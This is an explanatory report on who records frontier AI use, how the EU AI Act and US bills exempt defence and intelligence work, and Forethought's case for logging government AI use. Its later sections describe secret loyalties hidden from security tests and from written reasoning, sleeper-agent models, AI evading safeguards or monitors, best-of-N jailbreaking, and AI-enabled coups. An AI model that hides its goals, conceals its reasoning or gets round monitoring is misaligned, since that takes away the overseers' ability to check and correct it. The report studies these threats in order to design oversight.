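# Compulsory records of frontier AI use and exemptions for defence and intelligence

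## What a record of AI model use contains and who can keep it

A use log is a record that a computer system makes automatically when someone uses an AI model. It is separate from records of how a developer trained or tested the model. The debate over use logs mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them. Companies that run these models already log a great deal, mainly to bill customers and catch those who break the rules. Governments are deciding whether anyone must keep these records, for how long, and who may read them.

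There are three positions on compulsory records of frontier AI use. The first would require records of all use, including the government's own. The second would not require any. The third would require records of civilian use but exempt defence, intelligence and other national security work. The practical effect of each depends on what a log contains and whose machine it is stored on. The developer, which builds the model, and the deployer, which puts it to use, may be the same company, a company and its customer, or a company and a government agency.

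### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a tenant signs in to a chatbot, uploads her lease and asks whether the landlord may raise the rent. The provider has her account name, her IP address and the time before the model answers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers the consumer versions of Gemini models, also lists the prompt, the uploaded file, the answer, device identifiers, browser settings, approximate location and crash reports. A useful log also records which version of the model received her request, since two versions can answer the same prompt quite differently. Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a provider can save that text even where the user never sees it.

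Some records contain only counts. In *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments could oversee AI models in use, Ansari (2026) reviewed four providers' product documentation as of 22 May 2026: Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google, and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). All four report how many tokens (fragments of text, often a word or less) each request consumes, and count reasoning tokens separately. A billing record can therefore show that a model reasoned at length without showing what it reasoned about.

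Safety classifiers, automated programs that check prompts and answers for signs of forbidden use, also produce records. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer plans, allows the company to keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, so the scores can remain on file five years after the conversation is deleted.

Now suppose the tenant gives the whole dispute to an agent, a model that uses tools to search the web, run commands and edit files. Her one request becomes a series of steps. In each step, the model issues a tool call, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as part of the next prompt. The record of each step can include the tool's name, the instructions the model gave it, the result and which files changed.

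These traces are stored in different places. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes where they go for customers who use the company's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. If the agent edits files or runs commands on the customer's own machine, the files stay there. If it runs code in a container (a sealed-off workspace) on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic keeps the container's data for up to 30 days. Anthropic keeps transcripts of its hosted agents until the customer deletes them. A website the agent visits may keep its own record of the visit, under its own policy, and OpenAI gives its customers a similar warning about outside tool servers. Somebody who wants to know which file an agent changed, and why, may need a transcript from the developer, a disk from the customer and a server log from a third company.

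A log identifies the account that made a request, which Ansari distinguishes from the identity checks that banks must make on their customers. When a company builds a product on a developer's API, the developer may see the company's account but nothing about the person using the product. The providers' records also show the region that admitted and routed a request, but this does not prove which hardware ran it.

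### Content and metadata

A content log records prompts, outputs, reasoning text and tool calls. A metadata log records only who used which model, when, how much and with what permissions. OpenAI makes roughly the same distinction in its API terms, which class account details, billing and usage statistics as "system data" and prompts and responses as customer content.

Classifier results don't fit neatly into either content or metadata. OpenAI accurately describes them as metadata derived from customer content, but a label that marks a conversation as a likely attempt to write malware reveals a good deal about what was said. A rule that compels "metadata only" would need to specify whether it covers such labels.

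### Recording, retention, custody, access and review

Keeping logs can mean several different things. Recording means writing the information down. The retention period is how long someone must keep the log before they may or must delete it. Custody is physical and legal control of the log, access is the right to read it, and review means that a person or program examines it. A law or contract can require some of these and not others, and commercial products already do this.

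Anthropic has an API feature that holds a conversation in encrypted memory, never writes it to lasting storage and deletes it within an hour of its last use, so it records the conversation with almost no retention. For one restricted version of its Gemini 4 Argon model, Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment. Google employees may read flagged prompts and responses from customers on the standard online terms, but customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this review by default, even though the log is the same.

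Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS rents out models from several developers, goes furthest in separating the developer that requires review from the company that keeps and reviews the records. AWS's *Data retention* requires a customer who wants Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to first agree to let AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. AWS staff may review them. Anthropic requires this review as a condition of access but never receives the content. As recently as June 2026, AWS still required customers of the same model to share their data with Anthropic.

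### Who is able to record

The company that built a public chatbot's model usually runs the service too, and can record everything described above. Users can delete their chats, but some data may remain. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* notes that a file saved separately from a conversation remains after the user deletes that conversation. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have already read, even if the user deletes them, but disconnects them from the user's account.

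Business customers can often negotiate for the provider to keep less data. Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. Automated safety checks still run on the text while the model processes it. The customer can keep its own full log, which may then be the only copy of the content.

Zero-retention terms cover content, but providers may still keep some usage statistics, and the terms exclude features that need storage, such as file hosting. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even under a zero-retention contract. OpenAI retains images that its classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. Zero retention can also take work to get. OpenAI must first approve the customer, and in April 2026 Google's *Vertex AI and zero data retention*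 listed specific actions for customers of its cloud AI service to take in each of several areas. Microsoft lets managed customers of its cloud apply for changes to abuse monitoring.

The largest exception began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic started requiring retention for "Covered Models", whose abilities create elevated risk if misused. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six, all in the Mythos and Fable lines, with a minimum of 30 days' retention on every platform. The company says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it requires retention because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and this pattern is hard to detect if each request is deleted once answered. By Anthropic's own account, no employee can read the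 retained text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as after a flag, and each opening is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed a different approach, called Private Safety Processing. The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated checks run across related interactions and send OpenAI the category and severity of any alert, but not the text that triggered it. A customer that wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant material. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers at the time. It reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, and its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag.

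Anthropic has since planned a scheme, starting in phases from autumn 2026, that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. In the meantime, it offers some eligible organisations temporary zero retention on the Fable models. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers its ordinary commercial service.

| Service | How long the provider keeps content by default | Ways to shorten it | What lengthens it |
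|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days | Security or legal obligations |
| Gemini apps (Google) | 18 months | 3 months by choice; 72 hours for temporary chats or with activity saving off | 36 months or no limit by choice; up to 3 years after human review |
| Claude consumer plans (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Deletion by the user | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged |
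| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Zero retention, or logs without content, by approval | Legal duty or protection from harm; some features store data until deletion |
| Claude API, ordinary models (Anthropic) | Up to 30 days | Zero retention by agreement | Up to 2 years if flagged |
| Claude Covered Models (Anthropic) | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for eligible customers | Safety investigation or legal duty |
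| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models (Google) | Up to 90 days, suspicious prompts only | Exemption by default under a master agreement | None listed |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Google) | Up to 30 days, all prompts and responses | Zero retention for approved projects, if the developer offers it | None listed |

The retention figures go out of date quickly. Ansari's figure from May for Google's "Advanced AI" tier is 60 days, which matched Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* at the time, but Google had reduced the period to 30 days by November. His figures of 90 days for Google's ordinary tier and 30 days for OpenAI's API are still correct.

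Some of the providers' own pages also contradict one another. In June Anthropic said it kept ordinary API content for up to 30 days. In November it said it does not retain conversation content by default except for Covered Models, but the "standard" setting in its customer console still meant 30 days. Google tells customers that they must share Claude Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic says the data stays within Google's cloud. A customer or regulator would have to ask the companies to find out who holds those prompts.

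Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it too. The developer is also the deployer, its employees are the users and it controls the servers, so it can record everything, including reasoning text, and outsiders need not know whether it does. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, acknowledged a "significant information gap" about how companies use their own systems. They also thought it likely that a growing number of the most advanced systems would be used only inside the companies that built them, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. No customer's log would record the use of such a system. The periods in the table are terms for customers and do not describe what a company keeps of its own researchers' use.

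The developer has no record of use when a defence or intelligence agency runs its model on a classified network that the developer cannot see into. Its classifiers and reviewers can check that use only if the agency installs the classifiers on the network or gives the reviewers access. The agency can keep a record, and so can any contractor or cloud company that operates the hardware for it. Bedrock is a partial civilian parallel because the developer never receives the text there either, but a company other than the user holds the log. On a classified network, the agency using the model may also be the one keeping the log.

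Ansari rated twenty tools for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI use against adversaries of differing skill and role, and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself and wants to defeat the checks. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, based on commercial products. But whoever controls the machines also controls what is recorded on them, which limits how far an outsider could trust the log.

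### Accountability and deterrence

Accountability is the duty of those who use power to explain their acts to a body that can check the account and impose consequences. A log helps with the checking because an inspector can compare what an official claims to have asked a model with the prompts the official typed. Keeping a log does not make officials accountable if no inspector may open it or if a discrepancy has no consequences.

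People are deterred from misusing a model when they believe they might be caught and punished. A secret log might help to catch an analyst who uses a model to look up a former partner, but it cannot deter an analyst who doesn't know it exists.

Deterrence of adversaries is the discouraging effect that one state's military strength has on a hostile state. It also works through expectation, but the expectation is a foreign government's judgement of whether an attack would succeed, based on what it believes the other side's forces can do.

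## Which laws require records of AI use and how they exempt security use

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, will require automatic use logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk from December 2027. This requirement excludes most uses of frontier models and all systems used only for defence or national security. American laws and bills on frontier AI mostly deal with documents about risk, such as safety plans, audit reports and incident notices, although one Senate bill would require the military to record how it selects targets.

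### What the EU's logging rules require

*Article 12* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the supplier after sale and by the deployer in daily operation.

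The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. For every other high-risk system, the supplier has to work out what to record. Timestamps and error codes might be enough for one product, while another might need the full text of prompts and answers. The Act therefore doesn't specify whether compulsory logs must include content or only metadata.

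A 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors would fall short where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what or from human oversight that was only nominal. For example, a hospital's log could show that a nurse clicked "approve" without showing whether she had time to read the recommendation. The paper offers one reading of Article 12, not a regulator's.

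Two other articles govern log retention. Article 19 applies to the "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Article 26(6) applies to the deployer. According to datenschutz-notizen's commentary *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, each must keep the logs it controls. The minimum for both is six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* ties the period to the system's intended purpose, so some deployers will have to keep logs for longer. Other EU or national laws, particularly data protection law, can override the six months. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires of them.

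### Why the rules miss most frontier model use

A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one (Annex I), or because its supplier intends it for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as sifting job applications. Both routes depend on what the finished system is for, and a frontier model has no single purpose. The same model can draft a poem, debug a program or rank job applicants, but only ranking applicants requires a log.

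The Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* notes, but it does not require them to log everyone's use. Private individuals who use AI for purely personal reasons have no deployer obligations, and nobody has to log, for example, a tenant's chat with an AI about her lease.

*Article 2* of the Act, as amended in 2026 and reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer whose researchers experiment with an unreleased model on the company's own servers will therefore often need no log under the Act. But using a finished system for one's own purposes can count as putting it into service, so internal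 deployment isn't automatically exempt. Even then, it would need a log only if the use were high-risk.

### Postponement to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, with those for regulated products following a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The regulation, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the delay. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* now shows 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

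A supplier that lawfully puts even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the underlying frontier model with a newer one might well count as a significant change, and suppliers have good reason to do that often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

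The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for regulated products, including the logging rules in Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product safety law gives equal or better protection, so that these limits can apply.

The logging rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028, including those of Articles 12 and 19. The provisions it must match do not include Article 26(6), which requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. A factory that runs an AI-controlled machine may therefore have no such duty, even though the manufacturer does.

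### Who may read the logs

The Act also requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities that enforce it. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, may request documents through the national market surveillance authority, which can obtain them from the supplier or the deployer. The Omnibus lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for AI, demand information and inspect companies under its supervision. A company that refuses faces periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

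The rules on reviewing records are less demanding. Deployers have to monitor how a system operates and report serious incidents, but nobody has to read every log. An official can ask for the record of something that happened six weeks ago, but after seven months the deployer may already have deleted it.

The EU's six-month logging duty has no exception for police. Their duty to report risks and serious incidents, however, doesn't cover sensitive operational data. When police use facial recognition or similar tools on recorded footage, they must document each use in the police file. The market surveillance and data protection authorities can see that file on request, without the sensitive operational data, and also receive annual reports. The EU therefore already requires one kind of security body to keep records while letting it withhold part of them from outsiders, a much smaller concession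 than the one it makes to defence.

### The exact wording of the EU's defence exclusion

Article 2(3) has three paragraphs. Under the first, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security, whoever they entrust with the work. The second excludes AI systems only "in so far" as someone supplies or uses them "exclusively" for military, defence or national security work, "with or without modification" and "regardless of the type of entity" involved. The third also excludes systems that are not placed on the market or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there exclusively for the same purposes. The Omnibus amended other parts of Article 2 but did not change this wording.

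The exclusion covers use, so a ministry can buy an ordinary commercial model and take its own use outside the Act, including its logging requirements. "With or without modification" means the ministry needn't adapt the model first. The phrase about entities extends the exclusion to a private contractor doing the same work, and "in so far" prevents one military customer from exempting the model everywhere else. "Exclusively" is the main limit, since a system that also serves a civilian purpose doesn't fit the wording.

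The Commission's summary page, *Scope and objectives*, describes the exemption more narrowly than the legal text does, as one for systems "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. Hardly any frontier model would meet that test, since developers sell the same models to law firms and schools. Under the legal text, the exemption depends on how someone supplies or uses the system, so a general-purpose model can qualify.

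artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the military part of the exclusion by the EU treaties, which leave national security to member states, and by the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law. That explains why the EU left the field to others. It doesn't show that anyone else requires a log. A member state is free to impose one on its own army, and free not to.

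A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, thinks the exclusion may be narrower in practice than it looks. Other laws still apply, a future court ruling could align the Act's scope with earlier case law, and national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which is ordinary police work. Each of these points would have to be argued case by case, and meanwhile an agency that thinks it is exempt has little reason to start logging.

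### American frontier laws and the documents they require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of frontier models. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to have a written safety framework that explains how they assess and limit the most serious risks, and to report dangerous incidents. Illinois also requires audits. None requires a general log of who used a model and for what.

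The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte with text dated 22 July 2026, would build a larger system of the same kind. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The duties grow with the size of the developer. A "large" developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion.

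Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with reports at least every six months. The bill would require them to keep several things:

- An unredacted copy of each audit report, for as long as the developer has a frontier model in deployment and five years after that.
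- Any information that a developer removes from a published document, for at least five years.
- Each outside assessment and the materials that support it, for at least five years. Both the developer and the assessor must keep them.

These periods are far longer than the EU's six months, but they apply to records about the company and its models, and cover use logs only indirectly. The auditor may see all records it reasonably needs, so it could ask to read any logs the developer has. If an assessor relied on a sample of user conversations, that sample might count as supporting material and would then have to be kept for five years. The bill wouldn't penalise a developer that had kept no conversations.

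The bill's rules on incident reports also let developers decide how many logs to keep and for how long. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred, or 24 hours if somebody's life was in danger. The report would have to give the date, explain why the event qualifies and state whether it involved the developer's internal use. The bill would also require regular summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers would have a reason to keep some logs, since they would often need them to reconstruct an incident well enough to report it.

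If Congress passed the bill, it would also bar states from placing new obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. States could still regulate companies that deploy AI, and could set rules for buying and using AI in state government. A state could therefore require use logs from hospitals, employers or its own agencies, but it would have more trouble demanding them from the developer, at least if the aim was to reveal or monitor catastrophic risk.

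### Security exceptions in the FRONTIER Act

Unlike EU law, the bill does not exempt defence use as such, but several of its provisions allow for secrecy.

A developer that supplies a model confidentially for security reasons may delay the public report that normally accompanies a release. It must still send the report to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by the day of deployment. Developers may also black out parts of published documents to protect national security, if they explain why and give the Under Secretary the full version.

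The exception for lawful federal activity has no such backstop. The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as, roughly, a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon, acts dangerously without human oversight or escapes control. It excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A developer would therefore not have to assess the risk that the government's lawful use of its model might cause such harm. Because the frameworks, audits and assessments all concern catastrophic risk, they mostly leave out that use too.

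A developer would apparently still have to report some incidents that it learned of during government use. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model are both critical safety incidents, and neither depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. However, the developer may never learn of such an incident if it happens on a classified network.

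### Records of the US government's own use

US federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, but these leave out national security systems. An inventory might show that an agency uses a language model to summarise public comments, but it isn't a use log and wouldn't show what any official typed into the model.

Several 2026 bills would put duties on the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War. The Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, has the strongest record-keeping requirements of these. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the department would have to keep records of its decision-making and target selection for review after an engagement. A human commander would have the final say over any use of force involving AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous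 weapons. Staff would get a confidential way to report misuse and legal protection if they do.

That is a record of a decision, and a model may be only one part of it. A reviewer reconstructing how a target came to be on a list might need the prompts, the intelligence reports that the model summarised and the model's answers, or might make do with a commander's signed statement. The bill also centres on weapons, but the armed forces use AI for much more. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has said that his forces use AI tools to sift vast amounts of data in the conflict with Iran. An analyst's conversation with a chatbot might fall under "target selection" if it led to a strike, but probably not if no action followed.

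Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, introduced on 2 June, would restrict AI in nuclear weapons deployment, domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions". Such approvals tend to produce paperwork, but MeriTalk mentions no requirement to log AI use. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, from March, would bar the department from using AI to authorise a nuclear launch and prohibit autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation.

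A further bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act from Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, would make companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more report to the department (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The department would have 180 days to write rules requiring them to disclose their security practices, who has access to model weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. Companies would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report national security incidents within 72 hours, and serious flaws or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem was material.

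Under the bill, the Pentagon would learn more about its suppliers without revealing more about itself to outsiders. The bill also depends on what the companies can observe. Eight of them agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the department's classified networks, and if a model misbehaves there, the department may already have the record.

### Exemptions by purpose, by user and by contract

These rules exempt security work by purpose, by user or by contract, and the type of exemption affects what records are left. An exemption by purpose depends on what the model is used for, so a soldier and a contractor doing the same task are treated the same. An exemption by user depends on who is using the model. An exemption by contract depends on what the supplier and customer have agreed, so they can partly decide for themselves whether a duty applies.

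| Rule | What triggers the exemption | What it removes | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Purpose: exclusively military, defence or national security | All of the Act's duties, including logs | None that the Act requires |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | User: police holding sensitive operational data | Disclosure of that data | The log and, for biometric searches of footage, the police file |
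| US federal AI inventories | Purpose: national security systems | The entry in the inventory | None in the inventory |
| FRONTIER Act bill, definition of catastrophic risk | User: the federal government acting lawfully | Assessment of the resulting risk | Reports of stolen weights or lost control |
| FRONTIER Act bill, confidential deployment | Contract: confidentiality for security reasons | Prompt publication of the model report | The report, in the regulator's hands |
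| Zero data retention | Contract: the developer's commercial terms | The developer's stored copy of the content | The customer's own log, if it keeps one |

Article 2(3) is the broadest exemption because it removes the duty to record. The police provisions and the confidential deployment clause remove only some of the disclosure, so an inspector with the right clearance could still find records to inspect. Anyone who proposes to "exempt" security use needs to specify whether they mean removing the duty to record or only limiting disclosure.

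The table includes zero data retention, which is set by company terms rather than legislation, because those terms are the only rule where the law requires no log.

### One model in three places

Suppose that in March 2028 a hospital, a software company and a defence ministry in the same EU country all use the same frontier model.

The hospital uses it in a new triage system that suggests how urgently each emergency patient needs care. Annex III covers emergency triage, so the logging duty has applied since December 2027. The company that sells the system must have built in automatic logging, and the company and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A sensible log would show when the nurse entered the symptoms, which version of the model was used, what it recommended and whether the nurse overruled it. The Act does not require these exact fields, and data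 protection law may restrict how much information about the patient the log can contain.

The model's developer is a third party, not the supplier of the triage system, so it can keep deleting API content after 30 days as usual. If the supplier had relied on the developer's copy, the developer would have deleted the text five months too soon. If the system had gone on sale in November 2027 with the same design, the hospital might not need the log yet. A hospital that counts as a public authority would then have until August 2030 to comply.

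The software company uses the model as a coding agent that edits files and runs tests. The agent may take thousands of actions a day, but the AI Act doesn't require a log because writing software isn't a high-risk use in itself. Which records remain depends on the developer's terms and the company's own habits. The developer might keep prompts on its servers for 30 days, or keep nothing under a zero-retention contract. The company would also have the history of code changes that programmers keep anyway. If its recruiters began using the same model to rank applicants, the Act would require logs for that system.

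The ministry runs the model on a classified network, only for defence work. Article 2(3) exempts both the whole system and the contractor that operates the servers from the Act. The ministry may log every keystroke, either under its own security rules or because national law requires it, but the Act gives no European regulator the right to check. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a recruitment office or a military hospital inside the ministry.

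If all three had been American, neither the state frontier laws nor the FRONTIER Act would have required any of them to keep a use log. The HALO Act would apply only to the defence department, and only if the model was used to help choose targets.

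## The case for recording all frontier model use, including by government

Supporters of universal records mainly worry that a government could use AI to bypass the people who normally restrain it, and that a company or private user could do serious harm that nobody can later reconstruct. Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy, makes the argument about government. The arguments about private use come mostly from researchers writing about AI companies and cloud computing.

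Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026), which is mostly about the United States, calls for comprehensive logging of the government's AI use. The logs would become federal records, so the law would restrict when agencies could destroy them. Automated systems would flag suspicious AI behaviour to oversight bodies, ideally congressional committees or something like the FISA court, which approves foreign-intelligence surveillance in secret. Forethought would also let whistleblowers in national security agencies talk to Congress, and would give Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, more capacity to examine AI in those agencies. It sees the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass, as an opportunity to enact these measures.

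The logging proposal takes up one line of the article. Forethought doesn't specify whether the logs should contain full prompts and answers or only metadata, how long agencies should keep them, or who should have custody. Its flagging proposal suggests that the logs would include prompts and answers, since metadata alone wouldn't reveal that an official had asked a model to find compromising material on a senator.

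### The lost human check

Laid out in steps, Forethought's argument is roughly this:

1. Governments will use advanced AI for work that only they may do, such as fighting wars, spying and punishing people.
2. AI will replace many of the soldiers and officials who can now refuse an unlawful order or tell someone about it.
3. The companies that build the models often can't see how governments use them.
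4. AI systems can leave a much fuller record of their work than people do.
5. Records, along with people who can act on them, must therefore make up for the lost human check.

Militaries and intelligence agencies already use AI. Forethought cites reports that Claude played a part in the US raid on Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro and helped with targeting in the conflict with Iran. But a model that helps officers choose targets does not replace them. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar accept that the danger they describe depends on AI far more capable than that year's systems. They expect military competition to push armies towards automation, and want safeguards in place beforehand. Some abuses would also require much less than an automated army. A leader who wanted to prosecute political enemies could start with cheap software that searches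 everyone's data.

Forethought's example of the human check is South Korea, where several commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024. Bureaucracy also restrains leaders, because a plan that needs thousands of people is slow to carry out and hard to hide.

An alternative to logging is to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as those commanders did. Forethought also supports this, and calls it "law-following AI". A refusal stops an unlawful act when someone orders it, whereas a log helps only after someone has read it. But it's difficult to decide what the AI should refuse. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan objected that the law is often unclear and that breaking it has sometimes turned out well, as when the American colonies left Britain. Davidson agreed that a crude version might lock in too much of today's law. He suggested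 that an AI could instead predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. Whatever standard a government chose, someone would need a record to check how the system applied it in real cases.

Under many contracts, companies can't see how governments use their models. Forethought notes that these contracts often require zero data retention, and a developer may have no view into a classified network. Companies can still influence what happens there. In 2025, Davidson and his co-authors listed technically enforced terms of service among the safeguards that a government could not remove by itself. The 2026 article is more doubtful that companies can police government use. Both views can be right, because a model trained to refuse to plan a coup will keep that training on a network its developer can't see, but a contract term that relies on the developer noticing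 a breach is of little use there.

Forethought claims that AI systems are "in principle much more auditable than humans because they think out loud". An officer can plan a crime without writing anything down, while an AI agent typically produces text at every step, and other AI systems can search millions of pages of it for signs of trouble. This works only if the operator saves the text and the text reflects the system's actual reasoning. Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI systems that hide their loyalties well enough to pass security tests, and such a system might also keep those loyalties out of its written reasoning. The AI that reviews the logs could have the same hidden loyalty if it came from the same developer. In the interview with Filan, Davidson proposes having systems from at least two developers check each other. He imagines a military robot that one company's model controls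 and another's can shut down.

The conclusion is the hardest step to defend, because a log can't stop an order from being carried out. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that it already has. A small part of the army can win this way if the rest do nothing. Davidson thinks the same could be true of an automated force in which 10% of the machines were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing by default. Such a coup could succeed before an inspector read the logs. Automatic flagging would shorten the delay, but the court or committee that received the alert would still need time and power to respond.

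Records would be more useful against a slow takeover, in which an elected leader removes checks on his power one at a time. Davidson's example is Venezuela, where the process took years. If officials used AI to pick opponents to prosecute, a court or legislature might have time to investigate the records of that use.

A leader with that much control could also switch the logging off. Davidson and his co-authors concede that a determined leader might remove many of their safeguards, but they think many people who seize power are opportunists who would not try without an easy opening. Other powerful people also have reasons to resist losing their view of what is going on. A committee that had received flags every week would presumably notice if they stopped.

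Forethought also admits that some of its rules may slow the adoption of AI. It takes this drawback seriously because a democracy has to survive foreign competition, and it prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. Supporters of an exemption for defence and intelligence doubt that logging secret work can be such a safeguard.

### Secret loyalties and exclusive access

The coup report describes three ways in which advanced AI could make it easier for a few people to seize power. The first is replacing staff with AI that openly obeys one leader. The other two, secret loyalties and exclusive access, could begin inside an AI company long before any army uses its products.

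An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its institution but really works for someone else. The report describes how a chief executive might arrange this. He replaces his human researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successor, and eventually the company sells a later model to the army, without any human engineer needing to know about the loyalty. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. But Davidson and his co-authors described the deception they had seen by 2025 as basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard at that time to tamper with a major model without colleagues noticing.

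Exclusive access means a few people can use much more powerful AI than anyone else. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, or a government could merge them into one project. Within a company, security rules could keep the most dangerous abilities from ordinary employees while the chief executive demanded unmonitored access. The chief executive or a senior official could then use the system to plan political strategy, break into military networks or design weapons, and no rival would have a system to match it.

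Several of the report's recommendations depend on records of use. Suppose someone at an AI company asks a model how auditors look for hidden goals. The following week he asks for help preparing training data, and two weeks later he asks to change who can edit the training code. A safety researcher might make all three requests for good reasons, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time would probably allow them. The report recommends that companies log such activity with each user's role and duties, and later review it across many sessions. If the records showed that this user worked in the chief executive's private office, a reviewer would have reason to ask why he made these requests.

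Other recommendations involve stricter kinds of logging:

- Companies could restrict models without safety guardrails to interfaces that log and monitor every use.
- Several people, with help from AI, would review all early defensive use of powerful hacking abilities, and all offensive use. Someone would also have to show that the AI could not break into the monitoring system itself.
- Where a company keeps a powerful ability to itself, it would save the transcripts and share them with several trusted parties, such as auditors, the board and legislators from more than one party.
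- Companies would tell trusted outsiders who uses their AI, for what and with how much computing power, and publish redacted versions.

The last of these needs little more than metadata and a stated purpose. Davidson told Filan that monitoring large uses of computing power would help catch both coup plotters and AI systems acting against their developers' wishes.

To find a secret loyalty already in a model, auditors would need the training data, the code and its change history, because logs of its use would not be enough. Some of the report's other recommendations do not require logs, such as buying military AI from several suppliers, fitting autonomous weapons with off-switches and dividing command of those weapons among several people.

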